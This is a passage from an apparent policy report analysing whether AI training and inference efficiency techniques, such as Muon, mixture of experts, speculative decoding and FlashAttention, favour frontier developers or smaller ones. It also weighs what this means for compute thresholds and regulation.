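*SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues at Nvidia, 2026) compared the optimizers on mixture-of-experts models with 30 billion and 72 billion parameters, using up to about 5 × 10^22 FLOP. Muon had a lower training loss than AdamW in both models and did better on most benchmarks, although in the 72-billion-parameter model it averaged 80.8 on mathematics against AdamW's 84.0. This is evidence against the idea that Muon's advantage disappears at around 7 billion parameters, but it doesn't directly test the forecast by Wen and colleagues, which was for an ordinary Transformer trained on far less text. The researchers did not calculate a compute-equivalent gain, and they set Muon's learning rate by matching the size of AdamW's updates, a method that Qiu and colleagues consider incorrect.

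Their experiments also suggest an advantage of Muon that would not show up in small runs. A batch is the text a model processes before each update, and a developer with thousands of chips wants large batches to keep them all busy. AdamW does worse when batches get too large. Muon with batches of about 75 million tokens still roughly matched or beat AdamW's benchmark averages with batches of 25 million. Qiu and colleagues used batches of about 0.12 million tokens, so they expected their 1.4 to be a lower bound. Even if Muon saves everyone the same share of FLOP, it may save more time for a frontier developer, who has enough chips to use the larger batches.

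The best optimizer can also depend on the amount of training text. Wen and colleagues found that Muon performed best with up to four times the Chinchilla amount, but SOAP and a similar optimizer, Kron, overtook it at eight times or more. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) therefore recommends testing over a grid of model sizes and tokens per parameter, since a scaling curve along one axis can miss a change in ranking along the other.

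These comparisons mostly measure training in tokens or FLOP, which can leave out the time Muon's extra matrix multiplications take. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon beat AdamW in all 20 paired comparisons of test loss, but AdamW led on language models when both had equal training time. The reference version of Muon's update took more than half of that time. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found a similar pattern in image generators of 1.3 billion to 15 billion parameters. Muon was ahead at each step, but AdamW reached intermediate losses in less time.

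Better software can remove most of this overhead. Wen and colleagues cite work that reduces it to under 10 percent, and the Nvidia team has released code for large clusters. Without good software, a developer with little compute might gain nothing from Muon, and limited tuning would worsen the result. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, a single randomly chosen configuration had an expected penalty of 13.7 percent with Muon and 7.5 percent with AdamW. Releasing good code and default settings with a technique can therefore change whom it helps.

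### Mixture of experts

A mixture-of-experts model replaces some layers of an ordinary, or dense, Transformer with many separate networks, called experts. A router picks a few experts for each token, so a developer can add experts, and therefore parameters, without adding much computation per token.

In 2022 Clark and colleagues trained mixture-of-experts models at several sizes on a fixed amount of text and concluded that they were more efficient than dense models only up to a certain scale. In *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), Tian, Chen and colleagues at the Chinese company Ant Group attribute this limit to the fixed amount of text. They found that the best mixture-of-experts model for a given compute budget uses less computation per token than the best dense model and trains on more tokens. Their fitted formulas imply that it trains on about 1.3 times as many tokens as the dense model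 at 10^18 FLOP and 1.8 times as many at 10^22. A fixed dataset therefore puts mixture-of-experts models at a growing disadvantage as compute rises, which makes their gain appear to shrink.

This resembles the mistake of using AdamW's learning-rate rule for Muon. In both cases, the gain seemed to shrink because researchers ran the new method under conditions that suited the old one. This error could lead a reviewer who wants to avoid speeding up frontier developers to think a technique is safer to publish than it is.

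Krajewski and colleagues (2024) varied the amount of training text and split the experts into smaller ones, and found that the loss kept falling as the experts got smaller. Forethought draws on their work for a 20-fold gain over dense models at 10^20 FLOP, which rises with compute.

Tian and colleagues trained more than 300 models to measure what they call efficiency leverage, which is the compute-equivalent gain of a mixture-of-experts model over a dense one. They varied the share of experts active for each token from 0.8 to 100 percent while keeping the computation per token constant. The lowest share gave the lowest loss at every budget, and the gain from any given share rose with compute. They summarized the results in one formula:

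EL = Â^(a + d·log C + β·log G + γ·(log G)²)

Here EL is the gain, C is training compute, and G measures how finely the developer has divided the experts. Â is the share of active experts, with a small correction that limits the benefit of very low shares, and a, d, β and γ are fitted constants. Because Â is less than 1, a more negative exponent means a larger gain, and d is negative (−0.0761), so the gain grows with compute. For a model with a G of 12 that activates 3.1 percent of its experts, the formula gives a gain of about 7 at 10^22 FLOP. If the logarithm of compute is base ten, which reproduces that figure, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 1.26. A developer with a tenth of the frontier's budget would get about four fifths of the frontier's gain, so the technique favors the frontier only moderately.

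Tian and colleagues tested their formula better than most researchers do. They fitted it to gains below 6 and checked it against larger ones. Then they trained a mixture-of-experts model with 17.5 billion parameters, 0.85 billion of them active for each token, and a dense model with 6.1 billion, both on the same trillion tokens. Their final losses were within 0.01 of each other, although the dense model used about seven times as much compute. The mixture-of-experts model averaged slightly higher across benchmarks, 45.5 against 44.0, but scored only 35.7 against 48.0 on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. It also has nearly three times as many parameters to store, which a comparison in FLOP leaves out.

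This test confirms the size of the gain at one budget. The evidence that the gain grows comes from runs of up to 3 × 10^20 FLOP, so the formula's estimate of about 14 at 10^25 FLOP is speculative. The size is uncertain even at 10^20 FLOP, where the formula gives between 4 and 5, far below the 20 from Krajewski and colleagues, who used a sparser design and did not re-tune their settings for each budget. Both teams find that the gain grows with scale, which is more useful than its exact size for judging whether the technique favors small or frontier models. If they are right, Gundlach and colleagues understated how much of past progress depended on scale when they gave mixture of experts a constant factor of 2.

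*Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (Zoubeirou a Mayaki, 2026) gives no strong reason to doubt the measured growth in the gain, though its theory might seem to support that constant factor. It derives an upper limit on a model's error that falls with compute at the same rate as for a dense model when only active parameters are counted. Adding experts mainly changes the constants. If actual errors behaved this way, the exponents would be equal and the gain would be the same at every scale. But the limit only bounds how large the error can be, and real models may improve faster. In the paper's small experiments, with four experts active per token, increasing the total number of experts from 16 to 64 cut the loss from 2.73 to 2.37. The theory doesn't account for that improvement, which the paper attributes to experts specializing.

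### The record of forecasts

Two disputed techniques can't show how often forecasts succeed, particularly since people write little about forecasts that everyone accepts. Retests of published claims are a rough check on experts' judgment. Wen and colleagues list ten earlier papers or groups of papers on new optimizers, and all but one claimed a gain of at least 2. They retested five of these optimizers and measured no gain above 1.4. The result for SOAP was closest to the original claim, but that claim was only 1.4, and SOAP's inventors had tuned AdamW separately. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar gap between first reports and later tests of other innovations.

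Rankings can also change with a small increase in model size. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) examines how many times to repeat a small dataset during training. On text derived from Wikipedia, 36 repetitions beat 24 in a model with 35 million parameters. At 80 million parameters, 24 beat 36 by 0.139 in loss, a large margin. At that size, 16 and 24 repetitions differed by only 0.008, so a forecast that confused those two would have done little harm. Counting how often small runs pick the winner can therefore make forecasts look worse than they are, unless the count also considers how much each mistake raises the loss.

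Rankings also change during training. Wen and colleagues saw the loss curves of different optimizers cross several times as the learning rate fell toward the end of training. They recommend comparing only finished models, which some earlier work on Muon did not do.

Lourie and colleagues used small experiments to compare two places to normalize, and reached the answer that the field had taken nearly three years to settle on after an influential study favored the other design for translation with plenty of data. They trained models of 4 million and 34 million parameters, with at least 128 combinations of settings for each design at each size, then checked the result at 134 million. All of this took about as much compute as a handful of runs with a billion parameters, because one such run takes as much as 1,024 runs at 34 million. They already knew the accepted answer, so their result is weaker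 evidence than a correct forecast about a new technique would be.

They also measured how quickly tuning gets easier as models grow. The share of settings that came close to the best result rose from 7.9 percent at 4 million parameters to 28.1 percent at 134 million. Poor tuning can therefore create a false trend in either direction. If researchers try only a few settings at each size, a new method that is sensitive to its settings will do badly in small models and seem to improve with scale. If they tune the small model well but use a bad rule to carry its settings over to larger models, the same method will seem to get worse. Researchers can catch a bad rule by doubling and halving the main settings of both methods at the largest size, as Qiu and colleagues did, which takes little extra compute.

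A forecast is more credible when researchers know why a method works and can measure whether the cause persists. Muon's quick approximation becomes less accurate when some directions in the averaged gradient are very weak. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) measured how weak they become in models of 77 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In most layers, the change with model size was small enough that the approximation from the original speedrun should still work in much larger models. This is evidence that Muon will keep working at scale, but it doesn't show how large its gain over AdamW will be. *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026) proposes a theory in which Muon's advantage grows during training because it learns rare and common facts at about the same rate. However, the theory compares Muon with plain gradient descent, whereas developers of language models would otherwise use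 AdamW.

Knowing the cause also helps when a method fails at scale. Khona and colleagues found that the standard version of SOAP made the loss oscillate in a 621-million-parameter model, but the oscillations died down and training finished normally. At 8 billion parameters, the same fault made training diverge. They traced it to SOAP's reliance on out-of-date gradients and removed the loss spikes by using current ones at every step. The small model's final loss did not reveal the problem, and a reviewer who saw only the failed large run would have wrongly concluded that SOAP favors small models.

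## Who gains when a technique helps everyone equally

A technique with the same gain at every scale, as Muon may have, leaves the balance between small and frontier developers unchanged on some measures but not on others. Developers start from very different budgets, so the same multiplier can give one of them a dangerous ability and another only a slightly lower loss.

### The access effect and the performance effect

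Pilz and colleagues describe a model's performance p as a function of spending:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money a developer spends on training compute, f_h converts that money into operations, and f_a converts the operations into performance. Better chips improve f_h and better algorithms improve f_a. Either improvement shifts the whole curve of performance against spending. The access effect is the shift to the left, and the performance effect is the shift upward. Because both describe the same shift, a technique that makes training cheaper for everyone normally has both effects.

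Their model has three kinds of actor. Large compute investors spend heavily to advance the frontier. Secondary actors, such as companies that build AI tools into their products, invest significant sums without trying to lead. Compute-limited actors are individuals, academics and small collaborations. The model assumes that each actor's spending stays constant, everyone benefits from every improvement, and nobody can use an AI system trained by someone else. An ability X appears once performance passes a certain level, which nobody can reach at first. The large investor reaches it after one round of improvements, the secondary actor after a second, and an individual after a third.

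Heim and Pilz apply the same model to dangerous abilities. By the time the secondary actor reaches ability X, the large investor has reached a more dangerous ability, Y. An equal gain therefore helps each actor reach a given ability sooner but doesn't change the order in which they reach it. The order is less reliable for specialized systems. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, took about 10^20 FLOP to train. Pilz and colleagues put this at a thousandth of the compute for GPT-3. If a similar tool turned out to be hazardous, a fairly modest laboratory could be the first to train it.

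### A tenfold gain at two budgets

Suppose a frontier developer trains with 10^26 FLOP and a smaller one with 10^24, and both adopt a technique with a gain of 10. Their models are now as good as models trained the old way with 10^27 and 10^25 FLOP. The ratio between the two amounts is still 100.

If some ability required 10^25 FLOP with the old method, the smaller developer now has it, and the frontier developer already did. More generally, if an ability required T FLOP with the old method, a k-fold efficiency gain gives it to every developer with a budget between T/k and T. A reviewer therefore has to estimate how many developers are in that range. The frontier developer acquires a new ability only if some other ability required between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP with the old method.

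The gap in loss between the two developers shrinks. If loss is E + a·C^(−α), the technique multiplies each developer's loss above the floor E by 10^(−α), so it multiplies the gap by the same factor. With α = 0.05 the factor is 0.89, so the gap shrinks by about 11 percent. With α = 0.155, the exponent in the scaling law at the start of this report, it shrinks by 30 percent. These percentages don't depend on how far apart the budgets are.

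### The meek-models argument

Gundlach and colleagues extend this calculation over many years of shared progress. Their "meek" developer always spends $1,000 on training, which buys 10^20 FLOP at the start. A frontier developer begins with the same budget but multiplies its spending by about 3.57 each year. Both benefit from better hardware, which multiplies compute per dollar by 1.4 a year, and from better algorithms, which multiply its effect by 2.8. The meek developer's effective compute therefore grows 3.92-fold a year and the frontier developer's 14-fold. After t years the gap in loss is

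ΔL = A · C₀^(−α) · [3.92^(−αt) − 14^(−αt)]

where C₀ is the starting compute and A is the coefficient of the scaling law. Both terms in the brackets start at 1 and fall toward zero, so the gap first widens and then closes. With α = 0.155, it peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years, then falls to 0.09 after ten years and 0.01 after twenty. By the tenth year the frontier developer is using more than 300,000 times as much compute as the meek one. With the exponent of 0.057 from Kaplan's 2020 scaling law, the peak comes after nine or ten years.

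The meek developer catches up because loss has a floor, and techniques that help everyone equally lower that developer's loss toward it even on a fixed budget. The argument depends on these techniques because without them, the meek developer's loss would stop falling and the gap would never close.

The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI* (2026), a summary for general readers, concludes that users will find it harder and harder to tell the two models apart. That may be true of human readers, but even after twenty years, an ideal observer would need only about 220 tokens, or a long paragraph, to identify the better model with 95 percent confidence. Gundlach and colleagues calculate the number of tokens needed as about 2.65 divided by the gap in loss.

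They convert loss into scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and again find that the gap opens and then closes. The frontier developer's advantage lasts longer on tasks that require several correct answers in a row. They are unsure whether the argument holds for models that learn through reinforcement learning or from data they generate themselves, since these models are no longer just approaching a fixed distribution of human text.

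At the same growth rates, a tenfold gain on top of the usual progress puts a frontier developer whose effective compute grows 14-fold a year about 10 months ahead of schedule, and a developer whose effective compute grows 3.92-fold a year about 20 months ahead. If neither has reached a dangerous threshold, both will reach it sooner, and the interval between them will shrink by about 10 months. If the frontier developer has already crossed it, the interval will shrink by about 20 months. Governments relying on this interval to prepare would lose that time, even though the technique multiplied both developers' effective compute equally.

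### Why the compute gap still matters

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether developers with about a tenth of the frontier's compute can compete with the leaders. It reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Efficiency can make up for such a gap only if it is asymmetric, helping compute-poor developers much more than compute-rich ones. If both benefit equally, "a ten-fold compute gap stays a ten-fold compute gap." Of the methods the essay considers, only distillation (training on a stronger model's outputs) seems likely to help compute-poor developers much more, though probably by less than tenfold.

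This is consistent with the meek-models argument, in which the compute gap grows enormously while the loss gap closes. The dispute is over whether the remaining lead is worth anything. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks it is worth a great deal. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he suggests that a tenfold difference in compute may correspond to the difference between an undergraduate and a PhD student. He says that because smarter models are so valuable, companies respond to a more efficient method by putting the entire saving into better models and spending more on training. If so, an equal gain could widen the compute gap, since a compute-poor developer may be unable to raise its budget.

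Amodei was arguing for export controls that would protect his company's lead, so his estimate of the value of that lead deserves some caution. His account of what companies do with savings is more convincing, because it matches what happened after AlexNet. Heim and Huang similarly argue in *deepseek what the headlines miss* that the efficiency that let DeepSeek train its V3 model on about 2,000 export-compliant chips would probably let others build more powerful systems on larger clusters.

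The effect on performance may still be small compared with the effect of spending. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, attribute most progress at the frontier to a nearly 5,000-fold increase in compute. They found that technical progress had its largest effects below the frontier, where the compute needed for modest capability fell by a factor of up to 8,000. That figure includes innovations specific to individual developers and models, so it overstates what shared techniques achieved.

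### How the measure can decide the verdict

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) revisit the meek-models argument, which several of them helped to write, in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* and show that its conclusion depends on the measure used. If the measure has a maximum, as an exam score does, frontier and meek developers eventually converge on it. On a measure with no maximum, they converge only if it grows more slowly than log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which itself grows extremely slowly. A measure that rises steadily with the logarithm of compute leaves a lasting gap.

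Their proof concerns the very long run, but the choice of measure matters just as much for a single technique. Suppose the odds of a correct answer on an exam rise 4.5-fold with each tenfold increase in compute, and a model trained with 10^25 FLOP gets half the questions right. Before the tenfold gain, the two developers in the example score 18 and 82 percent. Afterward they score 50 and 95 percent, so the gap narrows from 64 points to 45. On a harder exam, where a model needs 10^27 FLOP to get half the questions right, their scores rise from 1 and 18 percent to 5 and 50 percent, so the gap widens from 17 points to 45.

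Fogelson and colleagues argue that a model's error rate is roughly proportional to the part of its loss above the floor. With α = 0.05, the smaller developer's model makes 1.26 times as many errors as the frontier model, both before and after the gain. If a long task consists of many independent steps, the length a model can complete at a given success rate is inversely proportional to its error rate per step. After the gain, both models can complete tasks about 12 percent longer, so the difference between those lengths also grows by about 12 percent.

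| Measure | Before the tenfold gain | After it | Smaller developer's relative position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute ratio | 100 | 100 | unchanged |
| Gap in loss | baseline | 11 percent smaller | better |
| Ratio of error rates | 1.26 | 1.26 | unchanged |
| Gap on the easier exam | 64 points | 45 points | better |
| Gap on the harder exam | 17 points | 45 points | worse |
| Gap in task length | baseline | 12 percent larger | worse |
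| Ability that needed 10^25 FLOP | frontier only | both | catches up |

Fogelson and colleagues also give a longer illustration based on data from METR, an organization that measures the length of software tasks AI can complete. A frontier developer and a fixed-budget developer both start at GPT-4 in March 2023, and the second follows the same path at about 55 percent of the speed. According to their published code, by 2031 the frontier model has an even chance of completing a task that takes a person about 1,300 hours, compared with 18 hours for the fixed-budget model. On one-hour tasks, the frontier model succeeds 99.8 percent of the time and the fixed-budget model 92 percent. The same trend can therefore support opposite conclusions, although these numbers are not forecasts. A programmer who checks the work every hour would hardly notice the difference, but one who wants to hand over a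 year's project would still need the frontier model.

On each of these measures, gains of the same size can reflect different gains in ability. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI capability works like a temperature scale, where each degree represents the same amount of extra heat. An 11 percent smaller gap in loss is therefore not an 11 percent smaller gap in ability. A reviewer can avoid some of this difficulty by asking about a particular use.

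Many dangerous uses depend on whether a model crosses a threshold of capability. If a model can already guide a novice through the key steps of making a weapon, improving it further may add little harm. An equal gain then matters mainly through the access effect, and the frontier's continuing lead matters only if it helps with defense. Other harms depend on quantity, such as how many targets an attacker can reach at once. Heim and Huang expect a compute shortage to hinder mass surveillance, which requires running models on a very large scale, more than it hinders uses by a single person.

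In direct competition, even a tiny lead can be decisive. Pilz and colleagues give the example of algorithmic trading, where a slightly faster system can take most of the profit. In chess, any cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion, so extra compute is useless against a human, but it may still decide a game between two programs. People who worry about concentrated power should therefore look at compute ratios and rankings in competitive fields, and at loss or exam scores in fields where a good enough model will do.

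### What makes an equal gain unequal

A technique can have the same gain in every experiment and still help developers unequally, because they differ in more than compute, for example in their hardware. Google, Meta and Amazon design their own AI chips, and Pilz and colleagues expect the companies' internal teams to get these chips earlier and more cheaply than outside customers. A technique may also need equipment that only some developers have. Eye on China's *Where Are They Now* notes that mixture-of-experts models require constant, fast communication between chips, while Chinese clusters under export controls have slower links. The technique could therefore save the same share of FLOP on such a cluster as on an American one, but less training time.

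Engineering staff matter because a published description is rarely enough to make a technique work on thousands of chips. Epoch AI puts junior researchers' pay at about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Developers with little compute have one advantage, since a failed training run costs them less and they can therefore try riskier methods. But DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that his company needed four times as much compute to match the best results, and attributed a factor of two to less efficient use of data.

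Private data and methods can outweigh a shared technique. Mertens and colleagues estimate that shared algorithmic progress made training 7.5 times more efficient over the period they studied, while some developers needed up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability. Comparing these figures exaggerates the importance of private knowledge, because the 61 is an extreme and the 7.5 is an overall trend. Still, a developer without enough good data may be unable to turn saved compute into a better model, so a reviewer should ask whether the technique relies on plentiful data.

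A developer with many users can benefit again after training. Heim and Huang report that AI companies typically use 60 to 80 percent of their compute for deployment, including running models for users, and that deployed models generate training data for their successors. Customers may not switch even if a smaller rival catches up in quality. Pilz and colleagues cite Google, which makes switching harder by building its chatbot into its search engine and office software.

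Legal limits on training compute can change the result most. Suppose a law bans runs above 10^25 FLOP. The frontier developer in the example has to cut its budget from 10^26 to 10^25, while the smaller one can stay at 10^24. If both then adopt the tenfold technique, the frontier developer makes up for the whole cut, and the smaller one can use a tenth of the permitted compute to match the best model the law originally allowed. A government would have to keep lowering the limit. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly rate, but *The Closing Window* reports estimates of up to 60-fold, so the limit would perhaps have to fall much faster.

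Where a threshold triggers safety rules instead of a ban, the technique can let smaller developers avoid the rules. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that a proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP would burden smaller developers and help their richer competitors. A tenfold efficiency gain would ease that burden for a developer that had needed 3 × 10^25 FLOP, but its equally capable model would then escape the rules. The threshold may already be too crude. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, quotes Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took no more than 10^26 FLOP and worries that compute monitoring may soon miss dangerous models. A commenter notes in reply that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more.

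Limiting loss instead of compute would distribute the gain differently. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and commit not to pass each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. A developer already at a loss limit could use an efficiency technique to train the same model with less compute, but not to lower its loss further, while developers below the limit could use it to catch up. The limit would remove most of the performance effect in pretraining and leave the access effect. Kaplan (2026) warns in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, so a frontier developer could still use the compute it saved to improve its model through reinforcement learning.

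## Training techniques and inference techniques

Inference on a laptop runs into different limits than inference in a data center, so a reviewer can't assume that training techniques favor frontier developers and inference techniques favor everyone else. That rule is natural, because only developers train models but every user needs inference, and it would be easy to apply, because papers usually make clear which stage a technique is for.

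### What limits each job

A chip has to read a model's weights (its parameters) from memory before it can calculate with them. Each token requires about one multiplication and one addition per weight. A 16-bit weight is two bytes, so a chip that processes b tokens each time it reads the weights does 2b operations for every two bytes, or b operations per byte. If the chip could do more than b operations in the time it takes to read a byte, its arithmetic units are idle part of the time, and the speed of reading memory limits the speed of processing.

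The H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 295 16-bit operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory, so memory limits it below a batch of roughly 300 tokens and arithmetic limits it above that. This ratio uses NVIDIA's listed memory bandwidth of 3.35 trillion bytes per second and half its listed speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second. The full speed applies only with sparsity, a feature that skips half the multiplications when a model's weights contain zeros in a regular pattern. Most models have no such pattern, and the University of Tübingen's *H100* page notes that the speed is then half as high.

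Other chips have similar thresholds. *Part 8 of How To Scale Your Model* gives 240 for Google's TPU v5e, which falls to 120 with 8-bit weights and 60 with 4-bit weights if the arithmetic stays at 16 bits. Combining the speed in Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) with the bandwidth in Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives about 280 for Nvidia's newer B300.

Training is far above the threshold because the model processes whole documents at once. Training Beam, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model, used about 50 million tokens for each update. Reading a user's prompt is similar, since all its tokens are available from the start. But the model generates an answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the one before it. With a single user, b is 1, and the chip reads every weight for each token. For a model with 8 billion 16-bit weights, an H100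 needs 4.8 milliseconds to read the weights and 0.016 milliseconds to do the arithmetic.

A company with many customers can generate one token for each of 300 people every time it reads the weights. An individual running the model alone might therefore pay about 300 times as much as a large provider's customers. *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference* gives a factor of a thousand, which is too high because the calculation uses a chip speed that assumes sparsity and counts one operation per weight instead of two. If each customer uses the service for ten minutes a day, a company needs about 43,000 customers to have 300 active at once. A fairly small company could attract that many, but a hobbyist could not.

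Mixture-of-experts models need larger batches because different tokens use different experts, and the chip has to read them all. According to *Entries for July 14, 2026* (2026), a blogger's notes on a technical talk, the batch size needed rises in proportion to total parameters divided by active ones. Beam has 501 billion parameters and uses 23 billion for each token, so it needs a batch of around 6,000. Mixture-of-experts can therefore save everyone training compute while giving large services an additional advantage at inference.

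Even large batches don't reduce the memory traffic from attention, the part of a Transformer that relates tokens to one another. Attention stores a set of numbers called keys and values for every earlier token and reads them back for each new one. Users share the weights, but each conversation has its own key-value cache. For Llama 3-70B, which has 70 billion parameters, *Part 8 of How To Scale Your Model* calculates that a conversation of 32,000 tokens needs a cache of 5.3 billion bytes. At a batch of 240, the caches take up 1.3 trillion bytes, compared with 70 billion for the weights. Generation stays limited by memory in almost every configuration it examines.

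A busy server can still be limited by arithmetic if it processes some users' prompts while generating answers for others. Epoch AI modeled a rack of 72 chips serving Kimi K2.6, a trillion-parameter model, with prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000. Generation alone was always limited by memory, which left arithmetic units idle. When the server used them to process other users' prompts, arithmetic became the limit at about 870 users, or at 130 users with prompts of 25,000 tokens.

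### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding uses arithmetic units that would otherwise sit idle. A small draft model proposes the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all in one pass. The main model accepts the proposals up to the first one it rejects, using a rule that in theory leaves its output probabilities unchanged. If the draft model proposes three tokens, the main model processes four per user each time it reads the weights, so the chip reaches its arithmetic limit at about 75 users instead of 300. Beyond that limit, processing rejected tokens takes time the chip could have used to serve other users.

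Measurements show that speculative decoding gives a smaller speedup as more requests are batched together. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested several versions of the technique in vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, in *Speculative Decoding*. One version made an 8-billion-parameter Llama model 1.73 times faster with one request at a time and 1.21 times faster with 128. *AgentSpec* (2026) reports a speedup of over 2.5 times for coding agents at a batch size of 1, but a slowdown at batch sizes above 32. In *JS$^2$* (2026), the speedup also shrank as batches grew and eventually became a slowdown in every setup, though the batch size at which this happened varied a lot between chips.

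Speculative decoding can also help large services, although these results suggest that it mainly suits lone users. *Efficient Speculative Decoding for Llama at Scale* (2025) cites a vLLM test in which the speedup fell from a factor of 1.3 at a batch size of 2 to 0.7, a slowdown, at a batch size of 48. Meta then rewrote much of the software, partly to stop GPUs from waiting for CPUs, and achieved speedups of 1.4 to 2.0 at large batch sizes. Epoch AI estimates that the best implementations triple generation speed and raise a server's total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2, and thinks most major providers probably use the technique. Providers may also choose batches small enough to leave some computing capacity idle, because their customers want fast answers.

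Speculative decoding favors small batches over large ones in ordinary software, but a lone user may gain less from it with a small model than with a large one. Liu and colleagues found that a draft model took about 12.5 percent as long per pass as a 70-billion-parameter model, but an estimated 37.5 percent as long as an 8-billion-parameter one. On grade-school math problems, the smaller model accepted more of the proposed tokens, 81 percent against 75, yet gained much less overall.

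### Compressed attention memory

A Transformer layer has many attention heads, which capture different relations between tokens. In the original design, each head has its own set of keys and values. Multi-query attention uses one set for all the heads, which saves much memory but makes the model somewhat worse. Grouped-query attention is a compromise in which several heads share a set. Llama 3-70B has 64 heads and 8 sets, so its cache of keys and values is an eighth of the size it would be with one set per head.

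The effect depends on how much of the memory traffic comes from caches. The table shows three cases for Llama 3-70B, with weights and caches stored in 8 bits. It counts only the bytes the chips read for each generation step, so the ratio is an upper limit on the speedup.

| Use | 64 sets of keys and values | 8 sets | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One user, 8,000 tokens | 80 billion bytes | 71 billion bytes | 1.1 |
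| One user, 128,000 tokens | 238 billion bytes | 91 billion bytes | 2.6 |
| 240 users, 8,000 tokens each | 2,587 billion bytes | 385 billion bytes | 6.7 |

Although the saving applies only to inference, a large service benefits by far the most. A single user would barely notice it while chatting, but it matters when they are working with a very long document.

Latent attention saves memory by storing one compressed vector per token, from which the model can recover the keys and values. Epoch AI's figures imply that Kimi K2.6 stores about 35,000 bytes per token, about a fifth as much as Llama 3-70B at the same precision, although Kimi is far larger. However, attention takes roughly four times as much arithmetic per generated token. This tradeoff is worthwhile when memory is the server's limit, but less so when arithmetic is.

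*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* credits these designs with making long contexts practical and recovering most of the quality that multi-query attention lost, but finds no good estimate of how large the benefit is. A developer normally has to choose the design before training, so someone running an open-weight model on a laptop benefits only if the model's developer chose one of these designs.

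### FlashAttention

FlashAttention is a training technique that reduces memory traffic. Standard attention writes a table of scores, one for each pair of tokens, to the chip's main memory and then reads it back. A sequence of 16,384 tokens, the length Beam's developers used in pretraining, has about 268 million pairs per head. FlashAttention works through the table in blocks small enough to stay in fast memory beside the arithmetic units, so the chip never stores the whole table.

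The technique saves time without reducing FLOP. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites a threefold speedup for some training setups and less for others. The technique also speeds up reading a long prompt, whether the model serves one user or many. It helps less when a model generates text, because each new token adds only one row of scores. A lone user therefore benefits mainly when working with long documents. A university group that trains models benefits much as a frontier developer does, if a version exists for its chips.

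FlashAttention works in training because arithmetic isn't the only thing that limits training speed. Beam's developers achieved 21 percent of their chips' peak speed in steady pretraining. They cut the time per training step by 10 percent just by replacing the software for a normalization operation, which had been holding up communication between chips. Because no chip can exceed its peak speed, all improvements of this kind together could have sped up Beam's pretraining by less than a factor of five.

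### Inference inside reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a developer may generate anywhere from a few to hundreds of attempts at each problem (Patel and AJ, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). Generating these attempts is ordinary inference, even though it happens during training. Reports measure generation's share of the work in different units. The Beam report, *Olmo 3* (2025), *Qwen-CUA* (2026) and *Maco-RL* (2026) count chips or the machines that hold them. *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (Iso, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) and *Online Draft Co-Training for Speculative Decoding in Large-Scale, Long-Context RL Post-Training* (2026) time each stage of training. *Divergent Paths* (2026) counts FLOP.

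| Source | Unit | Share used to generate attempts |
|---|---|---|
| *Divergent Paths* | FLOP | 89 percent |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | chips | 80 to 84 percent |
| *Olmo 3*, 32-billion-parameter model | chips | 71 percent |
| Iso and colleagues | time | 65 to 72 percent |
| *Online Draft Co-Training for Speculative Decoding in Large-Scale, Long-Context RL Post-Training* | time | 56 to 73 percent |
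| *Qwen-CUA* | chips | 50 percent |
| *Maco-RL* | chips | 33 to 38 percent |

Chip counts can understate how much inference a run needs, because the chips that update the model often have to wait for attempts. In the Olmo 3 run, they waited 75 percent of the time. In one experiment in *RL Systems Mind the Gap* (Chen, Cheang and Patel, 2026), training and inference each had 128 chips, and the training chips were idle 74 percent of the time, partly because the model solved more than half of the problems on every attempt and had nothing to learn from them. An even split of chips, like the one in *Qwen-CUA*, is therefore weak evidence that training and inference need equal compute.

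Reinforcement learning has also become a bigger part of training. In June 2025 Patel and AJ described spending on it as generally small compared with pretraining. Beam's developers pretrained the model on 6,144 chips for 21.9 days, then ran reinforcement learning on about 10,500 chips for four weeks, more than twice the chip time. About four fifths of the reinforcement-learning chips generated attempts, so inference used more than half of the two stages' combined chip time. Beam is only one model, and its developers believe this was among the largest reinforcement-learning runs by any open developer, so the proportion may be unusual.

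A technique that speeds up generation therefore speeds up this part of training, though by less. If generation takes a share R of each training step and becomes s times faster, the whole step becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (R/s + 1 − R)

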